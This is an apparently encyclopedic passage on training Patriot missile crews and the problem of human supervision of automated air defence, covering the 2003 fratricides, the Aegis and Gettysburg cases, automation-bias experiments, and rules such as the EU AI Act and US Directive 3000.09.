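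Hawley and Mares supported the Defense Science Board's call for surprises in training, but warned against simply adding the events of 2003 to the programme. The next anomaly will probably be different, and a crew that has memorised the Tornado case has only learned another drill. They wanted trainers to keep varying the surprises so that crews would learn to notice when their usual procedure no longer fitted.

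Retraining could teach crews to distrust everything, which would make the system useless against real missiles. Hawley and colleagues draw an alternative from the research literature, situation-specific trust, in which operators learn when the computer is reliable and when its advice is suspect. This requires developers to find out when the system fails and to tell crews honestly. Hawley and colleagues cite a study that found people can work with imperfect automation if they know in advance how and why it errs, although automation that is right less than 75 percent of the time is worse than none.

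To judge whether a missile symbol is real, a Patriot crew needs to know about the air traffic as well as the computer's overall error rate. If the computer mistook one friendly flight in 1,000 for a missile, only about 18 percent of the missile symbols over Iraq would have been real, because there were more than 4,000 friendly flights per missile. With 100 friendly flights per missile, the same software would show the same symbol, but it would be real about 91 percent of the time.

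Even a crew that knows the odds may have good reason to fire at a track that is probably friendly. Let *p* be the probability that the track is a real missile, *M* the harm if a missile gets through and *F* the harm of shooting down a friendly aircraft. If the crew cannot wait and the interceptor will hit whatever is there, firing causes less expected harm when *p* × *M* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *F*, which is when *p* is above *F* / (*F* + *M*). If *M* is ten times *F*, the threshold is about 9 percent, and the crew should fire even at a track that is 80 percent likely to be a friendly aircraft.

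These numbers are invented, but they illustrate a dilemma that crews do face. Graves and colleagues write that a fratricide "pales in comparison" with a weapon of mass destruction hitting troops or a city. Training in doubt is therefore most useful when a crew can act on its doubt by waiting a few seconds, repeating an identification query or calling battalion. Hawley and colleagues were unsure whether even well-prepared operators could adjust their trust to each situation, and they called for more research.

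### Practice hours and turnover

Expertise of this kind takes years. Hawley and colleagues cite one estimate that a novice needs at least 5,000 hours of practice to become an entry-level expert, and another that full expertise takes 10,000. Neither figure comes from a study of Patriot crews. The first estimate equates 5,000 hours with two years of full-time effort, or 2,500 hours a year. At a more ordinary 2,000 hours a year (40 hours a week for 50 weeks), 5,000 hours would take two and a half years and 10,000 would take five.

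Patriot officers could qualify for a crew position in about eight months, and enlisted soldiers in about nine. At 2,000 hours a year, that is roughly 1,300 hours for officers and 1,500 for enlisted soldiers, both less than a third of the lower estimate. The amount of relevant practice was smaller, since more than half of the enlisted soldiers' initial course covered maintenance.

Other organisations took much longer to qualify their operators. An Israeli Patriot officer needed at least 31 months of training and unit experience to qualify for the equivalent post, and an American air traffic controller handling en route flights needed 28 to 40 months. Israeli operators also took regular practical exams and came off alert duty if they failed. Hawley and colleagues do not claim these periods are the right length, and they offer no evidence on whether Israeli crews make fewer mistakes.

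Longer training helps only if soldiers stay in the job afterwards. In Armed Forces Journal, Hawley described Patriot units as "very turbulent places". The wars in Iraq and Afghanistan were one cause, but much of the turnover came from the Army's normal personnel system. He gives no average length of stay. The table shows how the share of posts held by people with more than 5,000 hours would vary with length of stay if soldiers arrived at regular intervals with no previous practice and gained 2,000 relevant hours a year. If they leave after *T* years, that share is (*T* − 2.5) / *T*.

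| Years in the job | Posts held by people past 5,000 hours | Posts held by people past 10,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 0% |
| 3 | 17% | 0% |
| 4 | 38% | 0% |
| 6 | 58% | 17% |
| 8 | 69% | 38% |

The estimate of 2,000 relevant hours is high, because soldiers have many other duties. If only half their working time counted as practice, no one would reach 5,000 hours in a four-year stay.

Hawley and colleagues suggested copying Army aviation, where warrant officers (technical specialists who rank between enlisted soldiers and commissioned officers) can remain pilots throughout their careers. Patriot already had warrant officers, usually former sergeants with long experience of the system. But in the crews that Graves and colleagues observed a decade later, all the tactical control officers were lieutenants, whose basic course devoted only part of its time to Patriot. The assistant was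 normally a sergeant, but in these crews more junior soldiers filled the role, in one case a private.

Hawley and Mares also proposed that Patriot units partly offset turnover with the training that airlines and Army aviation use to teach crews to communicate, share work and check each other. One Army study found that this training improved aircrews' performance as much as keeping the same people together. Patriot units could use it when they could not keep crews together, provided that each member was already competent.

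### The training demonstration

Hawley's team and the Air Defense School tried deliberate practice with soldiers from an operational unit to show that it could work for Patriot. Hawley and three co-authors documented the trial in *Reconfigurable tactical operations simulator (RTOS) operational demonstration in 5-52 Air Defense Artillery* (2007).

Patriot's equipment includes training software, but the team had found it unsuitable for the middle stages of training, between basic operation and advanced exercises. Staff at an advanced training facility often had to give arriving crews remedial lessons first. One difficulty is that automation leaves little room for gradual learning. Someone learning a manual system can begin with simple tasks and add harder ones, whereas an automated system may perform most of the job from the start.

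The demonstration therefore used separate training equipment, new teaching modules and expert Patriot operators as instructors. The team wanted to see what such training would look like, how well it would work and how soldiers would receive it. Armed Forces Journal reported positive results on all three counts. The article gives no scores and mentions no comparison group, so the demonstration is stronger evidence that the method is feasible than that it works better than ordinary training. The need for expert instructors could also be a serious obstacle in units already short of experience.

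By 2011, Army units could acquire stand-alone trainers to supplement the built-in software, but the Army had made little progress in reorganising instruction around deliberate practice, the change Hawley's team considered most important.

### The Patriot Cognitive Skills Trainer

The Army Research Institute's later project helps show how much had changed. Graves and colleagues used Hawley's work to frame the problem but gathered their own evidence, interviewing 55 trainers and leaders at the Air Defense School and in operational units and watching two series of exercises in which Patriot battalions prepared for missions overseas.

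Some of the observed training was close to what Hawley had recommended. Crews fought three or four simulated battles a day and reviewed each one afterwards, while skilled staff introduced new problems during the exercise. But the training was mainly about procedures. Apart from setting priorities, crews faced a real decision only once or twice a day. When a crew performed poorly, staff reran the same scenario or a close variation, and the crew tended to repeat the steps it had used before.

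Graves and colleagues built a desktop course to let trainees make more decisions in less time. Its five modules show a series of still radar images from a fictional war in the southeastern United States. Trainees choose or rank possible actions and identify the information that most influenced their answers. The problems include tracks that the system may have misclassified. The course then compares the trainees' answers with those of experienced Patriot specialists. Later modules provide less help.

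When soldiers of the 108th Air Defense Artillery Brigade at Fort Bragg tried the course, their ratings of their own understanding and skills rose in all 11 areas, and the increase was statistically significant in six. Chance alone would produce about one significant result in every 20 tests at the usual threshold, so six out of 11 is unlikely to be luck. But soldiers who enjoyed the course may have rated themselves higher in many areas at once. Their ratings also do not show that they would make better decisions in an air battle, where they must gather the information themselves and act within seconds.

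Another weakness of the scoring is that the specialists often disagreed about the scenarios, so the researchers used consensus answers rather than answers they knew to be correct. Trainees who score well have learned to think like experienced Patriot soldiers. This is valuable when those soldiers are right, but it could also pass on their shared mistakes, such as the pre-war belief that Patriot would not confuse aircraft with missiles.

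Commanders still acknowledged a training gap in March 2018. Army Times' *Army missile defense soldiers must learn more than just their weapons system* (2018) reports that they were reorganising a force that had shrunk from 26 battalions to nine and wanted soldiers to be more adaptive. The Army was also using tests of IBCS, its new air defence command system, to collect data for designing future training. These were plans rather than test results, and they are too old to show how well Patriot crews are trained in 2026.

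## "Patriot Wars" and the debate on human supervision since 2017

Hawley published *Patriot Wars* in January 2017 through the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. He wrote that he had become less optimistic about automated weapons. He aimed the report partly at developers of newer systems, such as self-driving cars, who he thought were assuming they would avoid the problems of older automation.

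### Positive human control and the dangerous middle ground

Hawley argues that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automated. Suppose a crew approves a share *r* of real missile tracks and a share *a* of false ones. The odds that an approved track is real are then *r* / *a* times the odds for all tracks. A crew that approves 95 percent of both kinds leaves the odds unchanged, so its judgement adds nothing. A crew that approves 95 percent of real tracks but only 19 percent of false ones makes the odds five times better. If the screen showed nine real missiles and 41 false ones, this second crew would raise the share of shots aimed at real missiles from 18 to 52 percent. These approval rates are invented, but they illustrate why a crew protects friendly aircraft only if it can tell real tracks from false ones.

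Patriot had operated for about 20 years under a requirement for positive human control. Hawley writes that nobody ever clearly defined the term and that the requirement had little effect on how the Army developed or used air defence systems. Officials could say they met it with little more than "a warm body at the system's control station". Checking that someone is at the console is much easier than checking whether that person would recognise a false track.

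Hawley also admits that he is no longer sure what "adequately trained" means for someone supervising a nearly autonomous system. He calls reliable supervision of complex automation "an unreasonable performance expectation". His own training proposals might therefore reduce a crew's errors without ever making the crew dependable.

Hawley places current systems in a "dangerous middle ground" between manual control and reliable autonomy. They still need people to step in at critical moments, but people who mostly watch a computer are badly prepared to do so. Hawley wrote in 2017 that the technology was "not yet that good", but the problem remains for any system that is right often enough for people to trust it and still makes occasional serious mistakes.

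Hawley thought the most important improvement since 2003 was that the Army now accepted that Patriot could be wrong. Instructors taught trainees to question the system's classifications, and firing decisions received more oversight. But he thought training was still too short and turnover too high, and tests of software upgrades still produced incidents like those of 2003, especially when events did not go as planned.

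### Three conditions for prudent use

Hawley does not oppose highly automated weapons. In a saturation attack, when many ballistic missiles arrive at once, operators who approve each shot could be overwhelmed. Operators who trust the system too little could do similar harm by interfering when it needs freedom to act. Hawley considers a high level of automation necessary in that situation, and he sets three conditions for using it prudently:

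- Users must accept that the system is fallible. They should build trust gradually, from experience of the situations in which it works well or badly.
- Crews need real expertise, which they gain by practising on difficult cases. Hawley thinks that crews trained in rote drills become brittle in the same way as the algorithms they supervise.
- Developers must be able to revise the design as they learn. Under the usual "irreversible waterfall", the military fixes detailed requirements at the start and leaves most serious testing until the system is nearly finished, when changes are slow and expensive.

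The first condition is hard to apply during a saturation attack, because crews have no time to decide how far to trust each classification. They must make the important judgement earlier, when they choose whether to switch to automatic mode. Hawley gives no rule for recognising when to make that choice.

### Normal accidents and high-reliability organisations

Hawley calls failures like the Patriot shootdowns "normal accidents", the sociologist Charles Perrow's term for accidents that are bound to happen in certain systems because their parts interact in unexpected ways. Yet Hawley also recommends the example of "high-reliability organizations", a term he takes from Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe. These, such as air traffic control centres and nuclear submarines, perform well for long periods in dangerous conditions. Their members stay wary and try to catch small errors before they grow.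 Hawley writes that Patriot units have never met that standard.

The idea that accidents are inevitable is compatible with the idea that some organisations avoid them if the first concerns whether an accident will ever happen and the second how often. A careful organisation can gain years of safety without making an accident impossible. If each opportunity for error carries an independent risk *q* of an accident, the chance of at least one accident in *N* opportunities is 1 − (1 − *q*)^*N*. With a risk of one in 10,000, the chance of an accident within 10,000 opportunities is 63 percent. Cutting the risk to one in 100,000 lowers that chance to about 10 percent, but it rises to 63 percent again over 100,000 opportunities.

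The label "normal accident" also fits the F/A-18 shootdown better than the Tornado shootdown. According to Jeffrey Ding's *Machine Failing* (2024), Patriot radars that operated close together and followed the same aircraft could produce false missile tracks, or "ghost tracks". Ding considers this relatively unpredictable and thinks it explains the F/A-18 shootdown. In the Tornado's case, testers already knew that Patriot could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, and an organisation that acted on its test results could have removed that hazard.

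### The Aegis comparison

In *Army of None* (2018), Paul Scharre describes watching a captain named Galluch and a crew demonstrate the Navy's Aegis air defence system in a simulator. Aegis has four settings for firing, and in three of them a person must act before the ship launches a missile. In the fourth, Auto-Special, the ship fires unless someone intervenes. Crews can combine the settings, for instance by requiring approval to fire at aircraft while letting the computer engage cruise missiles. This is close to the flexible automation that Hawley had wanted for Patriot in the early 1990s.

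A ship's officers and senior sailors begin writing the rules for these settings months before a deployment, and the captain approves them. On arrival, the crew disables the weapons with a hardware key and tests whether anything in the area would trigger a shot under the rules. Scharre writes that Aegis automation captures the captain's intent, while Patriot's captured the intent of its designers and testers. Galluch had served for 18 years before he took command of his ship, whereas Scharre writes that a 22-year-old second lieutenant fresh out of training decided to fire on the Tornado.

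In the simulator, the Aegis crew switched to Auto-Special with the key still in its safe position. When an officer turned the key, the system fired within seconds. Readying a Patriot launcher had the same effect in April 2003, but the Patriot tactical director had thought he was only preparing the launcher. The Aegis crew, however, treated turning the key as the decision to fire, and the officer turned it back as soon as the missile had left.

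Hawley told Scharre that Aegis crews learn from using their system constantly at sea, whereas Patriot crews train in a "sham environment" that makes them look better than they are. The Army judged Patriot commanders by how many trained crews they kept ready, so a commander who made training harder risked having too few. Hawley doubted that the Army would ever insist on the rigour that training needed.

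The Vincennes, also an Aegis ship, killed 290 people when it shot down the Iranian airliner in 1988. Scharre attributes this to human error and thinks more automation might have helped, because the airliner was on a commercial route with its transponder working. Ding puts more weight on the display. Aegis had correctly recorded that the aircraft was climbing, but the crew reported it as descending. The screen did not show the rate of change in altitude, so operators had to compare successive readings during a battle. An engineer at the contractor had argued for a rate-of-change indicator in the 1970s.

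### The Gettysburg shootdown of 2024

Scharre wrote in 2018 that Aegis had gone nearly 30 years without another accident like that of the Vincennes. On 22 December 2024, the Aegis cruiser Gettysburg fired two missiles at US Navy F/A-18s returning to the carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. One destroyed a jet, whose crew ejected and survived, and the other narrowly missed a second jet. Houthi forces in Yemen had been attacking ships in the area, and the cruiser's crew mistook the jets for incoming missiles.

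According to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), the investigation blamed the crew's "expectation and false belief" that IFF and Link 16, the network through which ships and aircraft share positions, were working properly. Both had been unreliable for weeks. Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets* (2025) reports that identification systems failed on average 11 times a day and that the watch team did not clearly understand which functions were available. The ship had also reduced its main radar's coverage while a helicopter landed.

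The Gettysburg crew thus failed Hawley's first condition, because they did not know when to distrust their equipment. But investigators held the commanding officer responsible for the decision to shoot, and concluded that he had lost track of the situation and that his team could not help him recover. The published accounts do not describe a computer firing while people stood by. The crew's misplaced trust in identification equipment was a narrower problem than the failure of supervision Hawley feared.

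It also shows that a high-reliability organisation can lose the conditions that made it reliable. Defense-Aerospace reports that the Gettysburg had operated with the carrier group on only seven of the previous 45 days. The U.S. Navy blamed too little joint training, poor cohesion in the group and a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser, meaning that people did not challenge mistakes firmly enough. The Navy has since spent more than $55 million to correct Aegis deficiencies and begun 15 training initiatives. The shootdown ends the clean record on which Scharre's comparison partly rested, although one shootdown during a campaign involving more than 30 warships does not show that Aegis crews are generally careless.

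### Software acquisition as the deeper cause

Ding, a political scientist, thinks both theories of accidents look mainly at what happens after the military puts a system into service. He thinks the more important decisions come years earlier, when officials and contractors write the requirements. Under the waterfall method, operators have little influence until the end. As a result, designers produce confusing displays, miss hazards that users would have noticed, and find known faults too costly to fix. Hawley told him about an early Patriot interface so sensitive that an insect landing on it could change the settings. The Army had already spent the money, so it fielded the interface anyway.

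Much of Ding's Patriot evidence comes from Hawley, whose third condition already contains the main idea. Ding's other cases provide more independent support. In 1991 a Scud killed 28 American soldiers at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia after a timing error built up in a Patriot computer that had run too long without a restart. Specialists had written a correction but gave it low priority because they did not expect crews to leave the computer running that long.

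For contrast, Ding describes the software that the Air Force used to schedule flights during the evacuation of Kabul in 2021. Its developers worked closely with users and fixed an outage within 12 hours. This is a single success in a very different task, as Ding partly acknowledges. Military software typically follows the waterfall method, so the method's use in several systems that had accidents does not show that it makes accidents more likely. Showing that would require comparing accident rates between similar weapons developed in different ways.

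Ding and Hawley disagree most about expertise. Ding doubts that more experienced crews would have made the shootdowns much less likely, because they would still have had too little time and information to overrule the computer. This is convincing for the Tornado, but another account suggests that useful information was available in the case of the F/A-18.

### Where human control belongs

That account comes from a 2018 report for the research organisation CNA by Larry Lewis, an analyst there who had studied identification problems in the Iraq war. He writes that an American radar aircraft had tracked the two F/A-18s and reported them as friendly. Patriot tracked them too, but listed them as unknown and did not match its tracks with the radar aircraft's report. It then classified the leading jet as a ballistic missile. The operator ordered the launchers to be made ready without examining the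 track, and had not been monitoring the information that identified the jets as friendly.

If Lewis is right, the F/A-18 shootdown involved automation bias in Hawley's sense, because the operator overlooked evidence against the computer's answer. Lewis adds that training and doctrine had not emphasised checking for such evidence, which supports Hawley's explanation. The technical cause is disputed, with Lewis supporting the account of a misclassified aircraft and Ding the account of a false track.

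Lewis uses the case to argue against relying on a person at the moment of firing. Misidentification accounted for about half of the civilian casualties that US forces caused in Afghanistan, often after someone had decided to shoot. Commanders reduced casualties there by taking steps earlier, such as studying normal civilian activity before an operation. In the F/A-18 shootdown, he points to the placement of the batteries, the lack of safe return corridors, and the failure to consult higher command. He wants international talks on autonomous weapons to focus on preventing mistaken attacks, whether or not a person approves each shot.

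Bode and Watts (2021), in *Meaning-less Human Control*, take nearly the opposite position. They catalogued automated features in 28 air defence systems and examined several shootdowns. They conclude that decades of gradual automation have made weak supervision seem acceptable, although governments never openly agreed to it. They argue that control at the point of use is decisive, and that operators must understand how the system selects targets, where it fails and what is happening around them, and be able to scrutinise the system's decisions. They want international law to make these conditions binding.

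The crew that shot down the Tornado did not fully meet any of the conditions, given their training, their poor link to battalion and the short time they had. The conditions therefore supply some of the content that Hawley found missing from "positive human control". But they would be very hard to meet in the saturation attacks for which he thinks automation is necessary. Lewis's approach handles that case better, because planners can choose flight routes and firing rules before an attack begins. It offers less protection against events the planners did not expect.

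### Experiments on automation bias

Two related experiments have tested how people use automated advice. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023, published 2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants first identified a military target themselves, then received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answer. A person shows automation bias by abandoning a correct answer to follow a mistaken algorithm, and algorithm aversion by rejecting good advice because it comes from an algorithm.

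The results formed the curve in the title. People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust the algorithm. Those with a little knowledge tended to rely on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among those who knew most.

For *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026) ran the same experiment in May 2025 with cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. Of 529 cadets invited, 236 completed it. The cadets were less prone to automation bias than 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier sample. The researchers suggest that military education and exposure to AI helped, but acknowledge they cannot prove it. The cadets were volunteers whom the academy had already selected, and the comparison group came from nine countries.

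These findings fit Hawley's view that preparation affects trust, but the experiments tested only a small part of his argument and did not test his claims about vigilance, skill decay and mode confusion. Cadets typically finished the survey in 12 minutes. They did not watch a quiet screen for hours, lose skills over months or supervise a weapon that would fire if they hesitated. General knowledge of AI also differs from knowing when a particular radar misclassifies aircraft.

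Kahn and colleagues cite earlier research that bears more directly on the dangerous middle ground, a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, who reported that people made more automation bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. Kahn and colleagues also warn about the opposite mistake, algorithm aversion. They class the Vincennes shootdown as an example because the crew rejected correct information from Aegis, though Ding's account of the display suggests that some of the crew may have misread it.

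### Rules on human oversight

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, disregard or stop it, and stay aware of their tendency to over-rely on it, which the Act calls automation bias. For some systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The Patriot batteries that reinforced each other's error in 2003 show why such checks need to be independent. The Act does not cover systems used exclusively for military purposes.

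Military agreements are less binding. Kahn and colleagues quote a US-led political declaration that urges states to train personnel to understand military AI and reduce the risk of automation bias. Nearly 60 countries had endorsed it by October 2024. A draft text from United Nations talks in May 2025 called for measures to "detect, correct or mitigate" the bias. Neither sets a performance level that crews must reach.

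The main American policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, whose current version the Department of Defense issued in January 2023. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, and calls for realistic testing and for training in a system's limits. It exempts from a special senior review some supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles against saturation attacks. Patriot's missile defence role fits that description fairly well, so the exemption covers the kind of weapon whose supervision failed in 2003.

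A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year, as CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports. A week later Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to the defence secretary, concerned that a hurried revision might shorten testing or limit operators' ability to exercise judgement (Gallego 2026). The Office of Senator Gallego says he asked how the new text would prevent friendly fire by autonomous or AI-enabled systems. The update was due by 3 September. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* reported that it was still pending in July, so the 2023 wording may since have changed.
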